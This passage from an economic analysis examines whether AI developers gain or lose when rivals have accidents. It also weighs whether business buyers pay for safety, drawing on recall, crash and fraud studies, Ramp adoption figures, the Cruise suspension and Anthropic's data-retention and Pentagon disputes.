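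A developer that claims to be safer than its rivals can lose more business when it has an accident itself. *The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006), a study of American car recalls from 1975 to 1999, found that highly regarded makers suffered a larger market penalty than others when they recalled cars, which fits the idea that buyers had expected more of them. If a moderate accident cost a safety-branded developer 30% of its business rather than 20%, cutting its accident risk by one percentage point would be worth $0.3 billion instead of $0.2 billion. Advertising its safety would therefore give the developer more reason both to prevent accidents and to hide them.

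An accident at a safety-branded developer could help or hurt its rivals. Customers who chose it for its safety would look for a new supplier, but some might decide that if the careful company couldn't prevent an accident, no developer could.

### What the model leaves out

The formula treats a lost dollar of revenue as a lost dollar of profit, although a developer with fewer customers also spends less on running its models. If serving customers took half of its revenue, *i* would gain $2.5 billion in the minor case and lose $30 billion in the severe one. In the short run, the formula without this adjustment may be more accurate for a company like Anthropic, which has already committed to buying a lot of computing capacity.

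The model also covers only one accident at a time. Customers who blame *j* for its first accident may blame AI itself by the third. In the same way, early prohibition laws helped breweries in neighbouring states until too many states had passed them. A developer that gained from each of two minor accidents could lose from a similar third.

Adding competitors makes shared fate more likely. If four equal rivals split the $10 billion that *i* wins in the moderate case, each gets $2.5 billion but still loses $10 billion of its own business, so each ends up $7.5 billion worse off. In *Producer Liability and Competition Policy*, Baniak, Grajzl and Guse (2014) study companies that share one reputation for safety and can't set themselves apart, and find that their incentive to take precautions depends on market structure. Trout concludes from this and related work that reputation does less to keep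 companies careful as competition increases.

Some accidents also have little to do with how much a developer is willing to spend. Trout points out that even selfless developers can cause a disaster if each decides alone whether its model is safe, because one mistake is enough. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, the chance that at least one would release such a model would be about 23%.

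Taken literally, the minor case gives *i* a motive to cause *j*'s accidents, since each one is worth $5 billion to *i*. The model leaves out sabotage because a company caught doing it would face prosecution and probably lose far more than it had gained. Staying silent is a more realistic temptation, because if an engineer at *i* noticed a security hole in *j*'s product and told nobody, it would be very hard for anyone to find out.

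## What accidents did to competitors in other industries

Nobody has good figures for how many customers would leave an AI developer after a rival's accident, or where they would go. In other industries, economists have studied what happened to competitors after bankruptcies, plane crashes, frauds and product recalls. In most of these cases competitors lost on average. Some airlines and software companies gained, mainly those that sold nearly the same thing as the company in trouble. After toy and car recalls, however, close similarity often hurt competitors, because buyers suspected similar products of having the same fault.

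### How an event study works

Much of this research uses event studies, which measure how far share prices depart from their expected path when news arrives. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009) explain the method in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, a paper about toys. The researcher uses a period before the news to estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, then predicts the shares' returns for the days around the news. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one, and the cumulative abnormal return is the sum of abnormal returns over several days.

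Suppose an airline's shares usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. On the day a competitor's plane crashes, the market rises 1% but the airline's shares fall 0.8%, so its abnormal return is −2%. If the airline was worth $10 billion, the crash, or something else that happened that day, left it worth about $200 million less than expected.

Overlapping news can make it hard to tell how a recall affected competitors. On 2 August 2007 the toy maker Mattel recalled almost a million toys with too much lead in their paint, and shares in a competitor, RC2, dropped sharply. RC2 had also announced disappointing profits that day, so the drop may not have been contagion. Freedman and colleagues examined 25 toy recalls, and 23 of them came within ten days of another recall. The researchers therefore couldn't separate the effect of a company's own recall from the effect of its competitors' recalls.

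The result can also depend on how many days the researcher counts. When RC2 recalled more toys that September, its shares returned 9.1 percentage points less than predicted on the day. Over 11 days the estimated loss was only 3.2 points, and the margin of error included zero. An event study also measures investors' guesses about the future, which can be wrong, and it works only for companies whose shares trade publicly.

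### Bankruptcies and plane crashes

Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, measured how a company's bankruptcy affects the value of its competitors. Bankruptcies raise the same question as accidents, because competitors may gain the failed company's customers or turn out to share its problems. On average, a portfolio of competitors weighted by company size lost 1% of its value, so competitors worth $50 billion together would have lost $500 million.

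The loss was larger in industries with a lot of debt and in those where the bankrupt company's share price usually moved with its competitors'. EventStudyTools' *Competitive Dynamics*, a guide to this research, dates the sample to 1970–1989 and reports that competitors gained about 2.2% in concentrated industries with little debt. A concentrated industry has only a few sellers, so each survivor can expect a large portion of the customers leaving the bankrupt company. Debt may matter because serving new customers costs money, and a company that already owes a lot may be unable to borrow more.

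The same event can affect competitors differently in different industries. Cheng and McDonald, in *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, found that surviving airlines' shares rose when another airline went bankrupt, while surviving railroads' shares fell when another railroad did. They attribute the difference to market structure. One possible reason is that a passenger can often take another airline on the same route, whereas a factory beside one railroad's track may have no other railroad to use.

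Route overlap is central to the best study of accidents in this group. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, wanted to know whether passengers respond to a crash by switching airlines, by flying less, or both. An average for all the other airlines can't answer that, because the two reactions partly cancel out. So they measured how much each airline's markets overlapped with those of the airline that crashed, and fitted an equation of this form:

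abnormal return = α + β × overlap

Here α is the effect on an airline that doesn't compete with the crashed one, so it captures any general fear of flying. β is the extra effect of competing directly, so it captures switching. Suppose α is −1% and β is 4%. An airline with no overlap loses 1%, one with a quarter of its markets in common sees no net change, and one with half gains 1%.

Those numbers are invented, but Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both effects in American data from 1978 to 1996. A crash could therefore help an airline's closest competitors and hurt more distant ones. But passengers may react less than investors. Freedman and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Borenstein and Zimmerman, which found that crashes had little or no effect on demand for flights.

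### When a competitor is accused of fraud

Accusations of financial misconduct in the software industry show a similar pattern. *When an Industry Peer Is Accused of Financial Misconduct* (Naumovska and Lavie, 2021) studied how such accusations affected other companies' share prices and who bought their shares. The sample covered 242 listed American companies that sold pre-packaged software, according to the researchers' summary in INSEAD Knowledge.

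Naumovska and Lavie's explanation concerns how investors group companies. An investor who thinks of all the companies as "software" may become wary of the whole group when one is accused. A more sophisticated investor looks at particular products and sees which companies could take the accused company's customers. They found that as the overlap between a competitor's products and the accused company's grew, sophisticated investors increased their holdings in the competitor by more than other investors did.

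A company whose business partly overlaps with that of an accused company can be in the worst position. *Stigma or Competition Effect*, a book chapter on corporate crime, describes a U-shaped relationship in which increasing overlap first brings stigma and then competitive gains. If a maker of tax software were accused of inventing sales, a games company might hardly be affected, a payroll software company might lose value because it looks like a similar business, and another tax software company might gain by winning the accused company's customers.

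*Investor Perceptions of Financial Misconduct* (Paruchuri and Misangyi, 2015) divides the harm to other companies into two steps. Investors first decide how far the misconduct reflects on the whole industry, and then how well each of the other companies fits the suspicion. A company can therefore suffer even when only one fraud has been proven in its industry, if it looks like the sort of company that would commit one.

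*Financial Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals* found that a fraud accusation against one company helped its competitors in less competitive industries and hurt them in more competitive ones. Contagion was stronger when the accusation was more severe and for companies that outsiders found hard to assess. These last two results agree with the worked model, in which severe accidents and hidden differences in care made shared fate more likely.

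However, fraud is a favourable case for the competition effect. A company can lie about its sales and still make good software, so customers have little reason to suspect that a competitor's product is dangerous. A crash or a recall gives customers reason to doubt the product itself.

### Cars and the blame for a country

Borah and Tellis (2016), in *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, studied online talk about 48 car models during a series of recalls. ScienceBlog reports that the study covered about 18 months and cars from Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler.

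Borah and Tellis used vector autoregressions, which predict several variables at once from their own recent values and one another's. For example, the method can test whether complaints about a Toyota on Monday help predict complaints about a Honda on Wednesday, beyond what earlier complaints about the Honda would predict. If they do, negative talk has probably spread from one brand to the other. Borah and Tellis call this a "perverse halo".

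Between 67% and 74% of the effect of negative talk about a car brand reached one or more other brands, according to the American Marketing Association. A 1% rise in concerns about a rival's model implied a loss of $3.8 million a month in sales revenue. The harm was greater between cars from the same country and between brands with similar market shares. A vector autoregression can't rule out every common cause, such as a television report about car safety that makes people complain about several brands, but such a report wouldn't easily explain why country of origin mattered.

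Nationality mattered even more after the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated the effect on the other German carmakers. They compared how demand for German and other cars changed after the scandal, and used a model of car buying to express the difference in money.

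The scandal lowered the value buyers placed on the other German makers' vehicles by an average of $2,057 and cut annual sales of those vehicles by 34.6%. That is a very large drop in sales for companies that weren't at the centre of the scandal.

The comparison could overstate the loss if some Volkswagen buyers switched to American or Japanese cars, because the rise in those sales would make the German makers look worse beside them. But the paper's interpretation is plausible, since German carmakers had long sold their cars partly on a shared reputation for engineering. That reputation would have mattered most to buyers who couldn't judge the engineering for themselves, and they were also the most likely to doubt it after the scandal.

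### The toys that nobody recalled

In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission recalled 82 toys, up from 38 the year before. Just over half of the recalls concerned lead, and 95% involved toys made in China. Freedman and colleagues used monthly sales estimates for infant and preschool toys from January 2005 to December 2007, based on a panel of more than three million consumers. They focused on Christmas, when families buy about half of the year's toys.

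Toy makers with no recalls sold about 25% fewer toys at Christmas 2007 than in 2005. Makers with a recall lost about another 30% on the type of toy involved, compared with their other toys. In the version of the paper published in 2012, Freedman and colleagues again found large losses among makers without recalls.

The economy was weakening by the end of 2007, so the recalls may not have caused the whole fall in toy sales. Freedman and colleagues point out that book sales were flat and that video game sales rose by about 43%, which makes a general lack of money a poor explanation. Spending on infant toys also fell less sharply than the number bought, so some parents seem to have bought fewer but more expensive toys.

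Parents couldn't easily act on their fears by choosing safer makers. In a poll that October, 45% of adults said they would avoid toys from China. Yet in 2007 the share of infant toys from outside China was at the low end of its three-year range of 2.5% to 4.9%. The two largest makers that produced outside China, American Plastic Toys and Playmobil, saw no obvious rise in sales. Supply may be part of the reason, because large toy makers plan their Christmas products about 18 months ahead and shops order about a year ahead. Even a careful maker might have struggled to produce many more toys in time.

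Mattel had 12 recalls. Its Christmas sales of infant toys fell 18% from the year before, after adjusting for sales earlier in the year, while the market as a whole fell 25%. Buyers may not have known that Mattel makes Fisher-Price toys. Mattel also sold many kinds of toys, so parents who avoided one kind could buy another from the company.

RC2 recalled 1.5 million Thomas the Tank Engine toys in June 2007 and another 200,000 in September. Other companies' sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 42.9%, about twice as much as other companies' sales of toys unrelated to Thomas. But when Mattel recalled Dora the Explorer figures, other companies' sales of Dora toys rose by more than 40%. Those toys, such as umbrellas and electronic learning toys, were unlike the recalled figures, whereas most Thomas toys are trains or train accessories. Freedman and colleagues had too little data to test these comparisons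 statistically, but they cite older research on car recalls that found a similar pattern. A recall reduced demand for similar-sized cars from other makers but not for the same maker's other cars.

Recalls that drew more than 100 newspaper articles in the next 30 days clearly reduced sales, while those that drew fewer than ten had no visible effect. All the recalls with the heaviest coverage were Mattel's, so the estimate for that group partly reflects what happened to one company.

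Share prices also fell across the toy industry. From their peak on 22 May to the end of the year, shares in toy makers with recalls fell 25.6% and shares in makers without recalls fell 7.6%, while the wider market followed its earlier trend. Freedman and colleagues couldn't tell whether investors feared lower sales or the cost of new rules. A 2008 law then cut the limit for lead in surface paint from 600 parts per million to 90 for every maker, including those with no recalls.

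### Advertising after a rival's failure

A competitor that wants to avoid these losses might advertise its own products as safe. General Motors tried something like this in 2010, when Toyota recalled cars because of their accelerator pedals. According to Fang and colleagues, GM offered buyers incentives that its marketing chief presented as a way to give them peace of mind. Some of GM's most heavily advertised brands used the same accelerator pedal as Toyota. Experts doubted that the campaign would raise GM's sales, and buyers' opinions were mixed.

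GM ran into difficulty partly because it was selling reassurance about a component that it shared with Toyota. An AI developer needs to know what caused a rival's accident before it tells the rival's customers that its own models are safer, and it may not know for weeks. If the cause was a security hole in software that both companies use, the advertisement could be false when it runs.

Even an honest denial can hurt a brand after a competitor's scandal. In *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*, Roehm and Tybout (2006) ran three experiments on how a scandal at one brand lowers people's opinion of competing brands and the whole product category, and on how competitors can respond. Dentoni, Tonsor and Calantone, who review this and related research, report that a brand may gain nothing by denying involvement after a scandal has broken.

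One reason may be that people who read the denial connect the brand with the scandal. If a hospital has never wondered whether Claude could do what a rival's model did, an advertisement saying it couldn't may raise the question. A hospital that was already worried might still find the denial useful. So denying is riskiest before suspicion has spread, which is also when a company is most tempted to advertise, because it still looks clean. Apologies carry a similar risk for the company at fault, since apology advertising can draw more attention to the crisis, according to the American Marketing Association's account of Borah and Tellis's work.

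*Mitigating negative spillover effects in a product-harm crisis* argues that competitors should separate themselves from the brand in trouble, and compares two ways of doing so. In "bolstering", a company talks about its own merits, while in "differentiation" it explains how it differs from the brand at fault. An AI developer could bolster by publishing test results for its own model, without mentioning anyone's accident.

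According to a Bocconi University summary, Naumovska and Lavie recommend that close competitors of an accused company stress how similar their products are, so that investors see who can win its customers. They advise companies that don't compete directly with it to stress how different they are. That makes sense for fraud, where the products still work. After an AI accident, though, a developer would frighten people by saying its model was just like the one that failed. It could safely say that its model does the same job, but it would also have to show that the model wouldn't fail in the same way.

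### Cruise and Waymo

The closest case in AI is driverless taxis. Until October 2023, Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, both ran them in San Francisco. They had received their final permits for round-the-clock commercial service less than three months earlier, according to The Robot Report.

California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes how, on the evening of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk and she fell into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and then, KQED reports, dragged her while it tried to pull over. The driver of the first car fled.

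Cruise's conduct after the accident made things worse. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, said Cruise first showed it a shortened video that left out the dragging, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023). Cruise said it had shown the full video from the start.

On 24 October 2023 California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits with immediate effect. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. The state's public utilities commission also suspended Cruise's right to carry passengers in driverless cars, CalMatters (2023) reported. Within days Cruise had grounded its driverless cars nationwide, saying it wanted to rebuild public trust. It had already spent $1.4 billion that year, according to Fortune (2023). In December 2024 General Motors announced it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

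The suspension did not affect Waymo, as Newser noted at the time. The Truth About Cars' *California DMV Suspends Cruise Driverless Vehicle Permits* called it a major victory for Waymo, which was now the only company allowed to offer robotaxi rides in California. In April 2025, Alphabet said that Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week, about five times as many as a year earlier.

An observer quoted in Fortune the week of the suspension had expected a different result. In this industry, he said, "all company successes are theirs individually, but all failures are shared as a group". There were signs of that. San Francisco's fire chief had already criticised Cruise and Waymo for getting in the way of firefighters. Protests led by the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, targeted robotaxi companies in San Francisco and Los Angeles the week of the suspension, according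 to *Cruise Halts All Robotaxi, Driverless Car Operations Nationwide Following California Suspension* (Symon, 2023). But Waymo kept its permits.

The DMV could punish Cruise alone because each company had its own permits and the complaint was partly about Cruise's honesty. If the cause had been a sensor that both companies used, the regulator would have had good reason to stop them both. Waymo's later growth doesn't prove that the accident helped it, since Waymo might have grown as fast with Cruise still in business. The case is stronger evidence that one company's accident needn't harm its closest competitor, even when many people dislike the technology.

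### How far frontier AI resembles these industries

The table gives the effect on competitors in each case and the condition that best explains it.

| Industry | Event | Effect on competitors | Condition that explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many industries | Bankruptcy | Loss of about 1% on average; gain of about 2.2% in some industries | Competitors gain where there are few sellers with little debt |
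| Airlines | Crash | Gain from switching, loss from general fear | How much the airlines' markets overlap |
| Airlines and railroads | Bankruptcy | Gain for airlines, loss for railroads | Market structure |
| Software | Accusation of fraud | Gain for very similar companies, loss for partly similar ones | How closely the products compete |
| Cars | Recalls | Loss | Same country, similar market share |
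| Cars | Volkswagen's emissions cheating | Loss for other German makers | Shared national reputation |
| Toys | Lead recalls | Loss of about a quarter of sales | Shared production methods, few visible alternatives |
| Robotaxis | Cruise accident | No loss of permits for Waymo, and probably a gain | Separate permits and a fault specific to Cruise |

Frontier AI has few sellers, which favoured competitors in the bankruptcy research. But it also resembles the industries with heavy debts, where competitors lost. Anthropic has to pay for the computing capacity it has committed to buy whether or not customers stay, though not all of those commitments are debt. AI companies' shares also seem to move together, which was linked to larger losses for competitors in Lang and Stulz's study.

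Anthropic and OpenAI compete most for business customers, especially software developers, and less for households. If AI customers behaved like airline passengers, an accident at OpenAI would help Anthropic most where the two compete directly. Anthropic could lose sales where it has few customers to win from OpenAI, for example among companies that were considering their first AI purchase and decide to wait.

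The toy industry is the more worrying comparison. Toy makers used the same factories and the same kinds of paint, much as AI developers share training methods. Parents who didn't know who made a toy couldn't reward the careful maker, and many people don't know whose model they are using because a bank or shop has put its own name on the chatbot. Businesses that buy AI directly know which model they pay for, but their own customers may still ask them to stop using AI.

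AI buyers may judge quality by nationality, as car buyers have, since they already speak of "Chinese models" as a group. An accident at one Chinese developer might therefore hurt other Chinese developers most and send customers to American ones. An accident at OpenAI could likewise hurt Anthropic, because both are American.

Governments can already treat AI developers individually, as California treated Cruise. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic alone to restrict two of its models. But the DMV could reconstruct Cruise's accident from video, and regulators may not be able to tell as quickly why an AI model misbehaved or whether other models would do the same. Cruise's accident also injured one person, whereas after a disaster that killed thousands, a government might halt every developer's releases while it investigated.

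AI developers have closer financial ties to one another than competitors in any of these industries do. Bosch and colleagues could treat airlines as separate businesses that gained or lost passengers. After an accident at Anthropic, Google might win some of Anthropic's customers but lose money on its Anthropic shares and on the computing capacity it rents to the company.

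## Whether buyers of AI pay for safety

After the toy recalls of 2007, worried parents could hardly find safer toys. Companies that want safer AI can find an alternative more easily, because Anthropic advertises its attention to safety and its models do much the same work as OpenAI's. If safety attracts customers, these companies should choose Anthropic more often than price and quality would explain. Spending records can test this better than interviews, since almost any buyer will tell an interviewer that safety matters.

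### Which companies pay Anthropic and OpenAI

Ramp supplies corporate credit cards and expense-management tools to roughly 50,000 American companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026). Each month it publishes the Ramp AI Index, which shows what share of its customers pay each AI developer by card or invoice. The index is also publicity for Ramp, but it is based on payments rather than opinions.

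In April 2025 OpenAI had more than four times as many paying companies as Anthropic, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*. The later figures come from four of Ramp's monthly reports: *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, *Anthropic's breakout month*, *How did Anthropic do it?* and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. The March figures, and OpenAI's for February, are calculated from the monthly changes Ramp reported.

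| Month | Companies paying Anthropic | Companies paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | under 8% | about 32% |
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | 34.4% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |

By August 2026 Anthropic's share was 43.8% and OpenAI's 39.8%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

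The index leaves out foreign companies and American ones that don't use Ramp. It also counts every company equally, so a design studio with one subscription counts as much as a bank that spends millions. That matters for Anthropic, because two customers provide about a fifth of its revenue. Observers widely believe they are SpaceX and Microsoft, according to The New Republic. If so, one of Anthropic's biggest customers owns xAI, which failed the AI Safety Index, and SpaceX seems unlikely to have chosen Claude because Anthropic is cautious.

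Anthropic's gains in January didn't come from companies leaving OpenAI. About 4% of each developer's business customers cancelled in a month, and Ramp points out that widespread switching would have raised OpenAI's rate. About 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and the share of all companies paying both had doubled in a year, from 8% to 16%.

Most of the companies that became Anthropic customers were adding a second supplier. A company can do that without judging the first supplier unsafe, for example because its engineers prefer one model and its sales staff the other. But companies with two suppliers can move work between them quickly, so either developer could now lose business faster after an accident.

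By February, Anthropic was winning about 70% of its contests with OpenAI among companies buying AI for the first time, according to Ramp. First-time buyers had mostly favoured OpenAI in 2025.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is the best test of whether a company's conduct attracts customers, because it made Anthropic look different from OpenAI without changing Claude.

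In early 2026 the department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, whose contract was worth up to $200 million, refused to give up its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. By the next day Claude was the top free app in Apple's American App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. Anthropic sued in March, and the two sides were still in court in October.

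The contract was small compared with Anthropic's revenue, which was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. The designation threatened much more of that revenue, because companies that sell to the military might have had to stop using Claude in that work. Anthropic couldn't have known when it refused that the public would take its side, so the refusal looks like a risk taken for people who mostly weren't its customers.

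The App Store ranking shows that many people noticed, but it is weak evidence that they would pay. Downloading Claude is free, so people could do it to express disapproval of OpenAI, and a chart position doesn't show how many were still using the app a month later.

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, saw signs of something similar among businesses. Writing about Ramp's February figures, he notes that Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, is roughly comparable to Claude Code and cheaper. Anthropic still had more demand than it could serve. Kharazian suggests that Anthropic had become "cool", and that choosing between the two companies might come to signal identity, as the colour of a message bubble does among phone users. His examples are the singer Katy Perry and the senator Brian Schatz, who both took up Claude after the backlash over OpenAI's agreement.

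The timing doesn't fit his explanation well. Anthropic's share of companies rose 4.9 points in February, but Trump's order and OpenAI's agreement came on the second-last day of the month. Most of the companies that started paying in February must have decided before then. Some may have responded to Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements that month, which were also about company conduct, or to earlier reports of the quarrel.

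March is the better month for judging the dispute's effect. Anthropic's share rose by about 6.2 points that month, its largest gain in the table. If it would have gained 4.9 points again without the dispute, the dispute added about 1.3 points, or around 650 companies if Ramp's sample is 50,000. This estimate is a guess, because growth had been speeding up since the autumn and might have reached 6.2 points anyway.

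OpenAI's share also rose in March, by about 0.8 points, before falling 2.9 points in April. A boycott might take a month or two to show up in payments, because some companies had already paid for their subscriptions. But the April fall could equally reflect companies preferring Claude Code to Codex as a product. Companies whose staff first tried Claude at home might have signed up even later, which would fit Anthropic's own account of its sales.

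The same week also tested whether buyers care about precautions against catastrophe. On 24 February Anthropic's revised policy took effect, without the old promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. If many companies had been paying for that promise, some should have left or stayed away, but Anthropic had the best month in the table. The dispute may have drawn attention away from the change, and few purchasing managers had probably read either version of the policy.

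### When a precaution inconveniences the customer

In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping everything customers sent to its Mythos and Fable models, and the models' responses, for 30 days to help it detect new kinds of cyberattack. A law firm using these models for client work would have to leave confidential information with Anthropic for a month, mostly to protect other people.

According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic wrote that its data retention rule would "be unpopular" with customers used to having nothing kept, and could threaten the company's business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Customers complained on social media. OpenAI did not follow, and offers zero retention to eligible customers of its best models.

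On 2 September Anthropic announced a compromise, which TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* describes. An early version was due to reach customers on 23 November. It works as follows:

1. The customer still keeps 30 days of prompts and answers, but on its own cloud service, and it holds the encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's software, which the cloud service runs, occasionally scans the records for 15 minutes, looking for signs of a sophisticated attack.
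3. If it finds any, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversation and decides what to do.
4. Anthropic gets an alert too, but can't open the records.

Metz reports that Anthropic developed this with more than 100 customers, including investment banks and law firms. These customers evidently cared a great deal about data protection, and they also accepted a precaution against attacks on other people once it cost them little. Anthropic expects the storage fees to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage.

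The compromise probably weakens the precaution. A bank will want to act on an alert that a thief is using its account, but a customer that is itself the attacker will learn from the alert that someone has noticed. Under the original rule, Anthropic's investigators could have read the conversation, much as they did when they caught Chinese hackers using Claude against Vietnamese networks.

OpenAI, by contrast, is testing a system that would hide customers' prompts from the company even while its models process them. A bank would have good reason to want such a system, but it could make misuse harder to investigate. Competition over data protection can therefore push developers away from precautions that protect outsiders, and Anthropic faced the same pressure from its customers.

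Fable 5's hidden limits on customers who build advanced AI also drew complaints, but customers who needed Fable for ordinary office work had little reason to care.

It is hard to tell how much business the guardrails cost, because revenue figures don't separate customers who rejected Fable 5 over its price from those who rejected it over data retention. In an earlier letter, Kharazian called adoption of Fable 5 "mediocre" but linked this to companies moving to cheaper models. According to Ramp, some had set company-wide defaults that steered staff away from the most expensive ones. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter on data retention, but also on several Opus models that people disliked, a strong new model from OpenAI and perhaps the summer lull.

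### What caution costs the developer

Guardrails can drive away customers who dislike them, and a precaution that causes delays can lose a developer customers who never hear about it. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it delayed pre-training a new base model for more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model, and weights are the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports the delay and Anthropic's warning that such measures could affect its revenue growth.

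Anthropic also told investors that its precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained rivals. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, which quotes the warning, reports that speed matters because more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. That is more than $13.5 billion of the $16.96 billion in revenue given in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

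This doesn't mean that a developer that stopped releasing models for six months would lose 80% of its revenue. Many customers move to each new model just because it's available, and would have kept paying for the old one. A delay costs the developer the extra revenue the new model would have brought in, minus whatever the developer saves. If a new model would earn $500 million a month more than its predecessor, releasing it a month late costs about $500 million, plus the business of any customers who permanently leave for a rival in the meantime.

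Losing customers could cost more than delaying sales. Open models are about four months behind closed ones on average, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited by TechCentral.ie, so a month's delay could use up a quarter of that lead. The delay to pre-training may have delayed the release by less than a month if Anthropic made up some of the time later.

In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic was less certain about the benefits of safety than about the costs. Reuters reporters saw the prospectus in September, before it became public. They reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) that the company called safety work "resource-intensive" and described the returns on it as unclear. Anthropic also wrote that it believed "the market will reward" building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. If the company had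 strong evidence that safety was already bringing in customers, it would presumably have shown it to investors.

Anthropic didn't disclose what it spends on safety research. Earlier in September, it had said that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. That share understates the cost of caution because it excludes delays and lost customers. But some of that research also makes Claude better at following instructions, which customers pay for.

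### Coding ability and good timing

The main rival explanation for Anthropic's growth is that it sold the best tool for writing software just as companies began to buy such tools. Its share in the Ramp index first rose sharply in March 2025, by 3.6 points to 7%. Anthropic had released a trial version of Claude Code in late February, a year before the Pentagon dispute.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysts' report, estimates Claude Code's share of the market for coding tools at large companies at 54% and puts its yearly revenue at more than $2.5 billion. PitchBook sells research to investors, who may be hoping to hear that Anthropic's position is strong, but the report also warns that depending so heavily on coding is a risk. The market-share figure doesn't show why customers chose Claude Code.

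PitchBook and Ramp disagree about how hard it is for customers to leave Anthropic. PitchBook thinks a lead on capability tests lasts six to twelve months, but that replacing Claude is slow and expensive because companies build it into their compliance procedures and the systems that check and release their software. Kharazian says in Ramp's April report that switching between Claude Code and Codex costs very little. If he is right, companies that stay with Anthropic at a higher price must prefer it for some reason, which could be safety. If PitchBook is right, they may stay only because switching is difficult.

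The share of companies paying for Claude rose by 3.8 points that April even though, in Kharazian's words, Claude had "gotten worse". Users were complaining about outages, usage limits and disappointing results. This is some evidence against the view that quality alone explains Anthropic's growth. But companies often buy based on a trial from the previous quarter, and a product so popular that its maker can't keep up with demand is probably still a good one.

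The strongest evidence for the coding explanation is the increase in spending by Anthropic's existing customers. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, according to Financial Express, which usually means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Its total revenue had grown to about 13 times its earlier level over 12 months, so if the two measures are comparable, around 70% of that revenue came from customers it already had a year before.

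A reputation for safety can explain why a bank picks Anthropic over OpenAI, but it doesn't explain well why the bank then spends nine times as much, because Anthropic's reputation did not improve in proportion. A much better explanation is that the models became more useful and could work on their own for longer, which uses far more computing. Safety may have helped if the bank's security staff would have blocked the expansion with a supplier they trusted less.

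Coding ability and product safety also overlap. A programmer who lets Claude Code change a company's software wants it to do what she asked, report failed tests and not delete the wrong files. Anthropic's marketers would call this safety, though she might call it good coding. So Anthropic's success with programmers is some evidence that buyers pay for product safety, but it is almost no evidence about whether they pay for the other three kinds.

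Buyers also care about price, which limits what they are likely to pay for safety. Uber's technology chief said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget by the spring. According to Ramp, some of the fastest-growing suppliers on its platform in April sold access to cheap open models. The developers of open models can't monitor misuse, but that evidently didn't put these customers off. Few companies had bought access to such models, though. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that many businesses were sensitive to the cost of frontier AI, but that cheaper Chinese models hadn't visibly cut the number paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

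Safety might matter more to buyers if AI models became similar in ability. Anthropic warned investors that the differences between advanced models "may narrow", and developers whose models write equally good code have to compete on something else. Companies might then choose the more careful developer, as Lightspeed expects, or the cheaper one.

### How to separate safety from quality

A choice experiment could measure what buyers would pay for safety. Researchers show purchasing managers pairs of contracts that differ in price, quality and safety, and ask which they would sign. They then fit an equation to the choices, such as

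value of a contract = q × quality + s × safety − p × price

The numbers *q*, *s* and *p* measure how much each feature affects the choice. Dividing *s* by *p* gives the price increase that would cancel out the benefit of more safety. Suppose *s* is 0.6 for a contract that lets outside experts inspect the developer, and *p* is 0.2 for each extra $1,000 a month. The average buyer would pay up to $3,000 more a month for the inspections.

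Such an experiment should measure demand for each of the four kinds of safety separately, because a bank might pay $3,000 for zero data retention and nothing for an evaluation of biological weapons risk. It should also involve real money, because people tend to overstate what they would pay when a choice is hypothetical. The researchers could tell each company that one of its choices, drawn at random, will become a real contract.

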